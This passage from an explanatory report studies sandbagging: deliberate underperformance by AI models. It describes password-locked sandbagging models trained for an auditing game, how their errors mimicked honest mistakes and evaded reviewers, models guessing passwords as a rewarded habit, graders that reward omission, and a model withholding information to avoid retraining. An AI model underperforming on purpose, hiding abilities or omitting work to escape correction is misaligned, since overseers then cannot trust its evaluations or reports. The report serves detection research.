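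False confessions matter because honest reports may far outnumber dishonest ones. Suppose 5% of reports hide a failed experiment and the model confesses to 80% of those. If it also confesses falsely for 20% of the honest reports, only 17% of its confessions are true. If it does so for 2.5% of them, 63% are true. A reviewer could use confessions to decide which logs to read at the lower rate, but would mostly waste time doing so at the higher one.

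### Sandbagging and its lookalikes

*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability. The main worry is about safety tests, because a model that hides a dangerous ability may get weaker safeguards than it needs. The term would also apply to a model that can write the full summary of the migraine trial and knows that the user wants it, but deliberately gives the thin one.

A reader can't tell from the thin summary alone why the dropout figures are missing. The table lists four possible reasons and, for each, what would probably restore the figures.

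| Reason | What is going on | What would probably help |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model doesn't recognise that uneven dropout matters | More training, or a more capable model |
| Caution | The model is unsure of the figures | A source to check them against |
| Learned brevity | Training favoured short summaries | A direct request for the dropout |
| Sandbagging | The model withholds figures it could give | Removing whatever reason it has to withhold them |

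These are only rough guides. A sandbagging model might also give the figures when asked directly, to avoid suspicion, and a model that learned brevity thoroughly might ignore the request. To test any method of telling the two apart, researchers need models whose true ability they already know.

### An auditing game

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up such a test at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. A "red team" prepared five models and trained two of them to imitate a weaker model unless the input contained a kind of password. To prove that it had the hidden ability, each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test. The other three models were benign, although two had harmless oddities such as switching languages. A "blue team" then had to work out which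 models were sandbagging.

One question shows why the sandbagging was hard to detect. It listed furniture and instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments. With the password, the sandbagging model Cedar correctly answered 11. Without it, Cedar counted the five trombones as one, included a line about chairs that its reasoning had just excluded, and answered 8. These errors look no different from honest mistakes. The weaker model Cedar was imitating answered 6.

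The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the instructions and examine the models' internal activity for signs of deception. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
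| Oak | Sandbags on one security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second, while coin tosses would have averaged 2.5. After the first phase, it recommended Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Taylor, Black and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its stated probabilities, but its ranking of the models was also poor.

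Training worked best. A single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. One example can't teach a model much, so a large jump in performance suggests that the model already had the ability. The blue team ran out of time to try this on the security test or on Yew. Later analysis suggests that with more time, the team would have caught Oak and cleared Yew.

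Training on demonstrations sometimes improved benign models as well. A model can underperform without deliberately withholding anything, because it misunderstands the format or gives up early, and a demonstration could fix that. So this kind of training is better at removing underperformance than at showing what caused it. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know what a model can do.

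The study provides less evidence about sandbagging that arises naturally, because the red team trained the behaviour in directly. Models that underperform as a result of their own reasoning could be easier or harder to catch. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for a summary of a drug trial, the evaluator would have to detect that the trained model now includes the dropout figures. If the evaluator misses gaps, its scores would show no improvement, and the withheld ability would stay hidden.

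### Checks on current models

In September, Anthropic ran a much lighter check, in which a grader read 800 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5.1, 500 on chemical and biological risks and 300 on cybersecurity. The chemical and biological transcripts came from a version of the model without the usual training to refuse. No transcript scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and the company also found no sandbagging when monitoring internal use.

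If the grader recognises every case and finds none in 800, the rate is probably below 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence. If it recognises only one case in ten, that upper limit rises to nearly 4%. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and reading transcripts did not expose Cedar.

In adversarial tests at OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when pushed to do so. The tests did not measure whether it does this unprompted. Transformer, a news site about AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that the model is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. His concern deserves attention because of his role, but it is not a measurement of the model's behavior.

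### From missed gaps to strategic withholding

Weak graders could in principle lead to sandbagging. If a grader misses gaps, training does not discourage a model from withholding work. The model may then start to leave things out habitually, and later might do so strategically, though there is less evidence for each successive step.

There is good evidence that graders remove the pressure to be thorough when they miss gaps, at least among the graders tested so far. In the deletion tests, one grader usually gave the cut and full notes the same score, which gives an optimiser no reason to prefer the full notes. Much of an agent's work avoids this problem because a program with a missing function fails its tests, but the agent's account of its work is more exposed. Some graders may even reward omission. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites audits in which automated reviewers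 penalised statements that were critical or flagged risks. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a reviewer given only the manuscript favoured honest but narrow framings. An agent could score well with both kinds of reviewer by reporting one small, clean result and leaving out the experiments around it.

Under the formula from the training experiments, though, training won't make a model omit the dropout more often if a summary earns the same score with or without it. A model that omits it from 10% of its summaries before training will still omit it from 10% afterward. If omitting it scored a quarter of a point higher, with β = 0.25, the rate would rise to 23%. A length penalty or fewer flagged errors could easily create that advantage. In experiments, small models did learn to omit information under factuality rewards, but no published experiment shows this for the reports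 of today's leading agents.

The nearest evidence from a leading model concerns guessing passwords rather than omitting information. A small share of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 showed a login screen without supplying a password, and rewarded the model for guessing one. When Anthropic then tried tasks that had not had this fault in training, the model guessed in every run. This suggests a rewarded habit can spread to other tasks, but all the other production Claude models did the same, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the faulty tasks. Guessing a password is also an action, which a grader may notice more easily than an omission.

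There is almost no direct evidence that a habit of omission turns into a strategy. Taylor, Black and colleagues suggest that training could produce hidden underperformance by accident. If developers train a model not to refuse, but penalise only open refusals, it may learn to give poor answers instead. A grader that misses gaps would make this easier, because a poor answer can look complete. But the researchers offer this only as a possibility, and their own sandbagging models didn't arise that way. Even if a model did learn to answer unwelcome requests poorly, it could do so by reflex rather than as part of a plan.

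An experiment could distinguish learned brevity from deliberate omission by asking a model to summarise the same trial under two sets of instructions, differing only in the consequences of a full summary. Under one set, a full summary would lead the developer to retrain the model, and under the other it would change nothing. If the model had only learned to be brief, it should leave out the dropout figures equally often under both. If it left them out more often when it faced retraining, but could state them correctly when asked, neither brevity nor inability would explain the result. None of these studies made that comparison.
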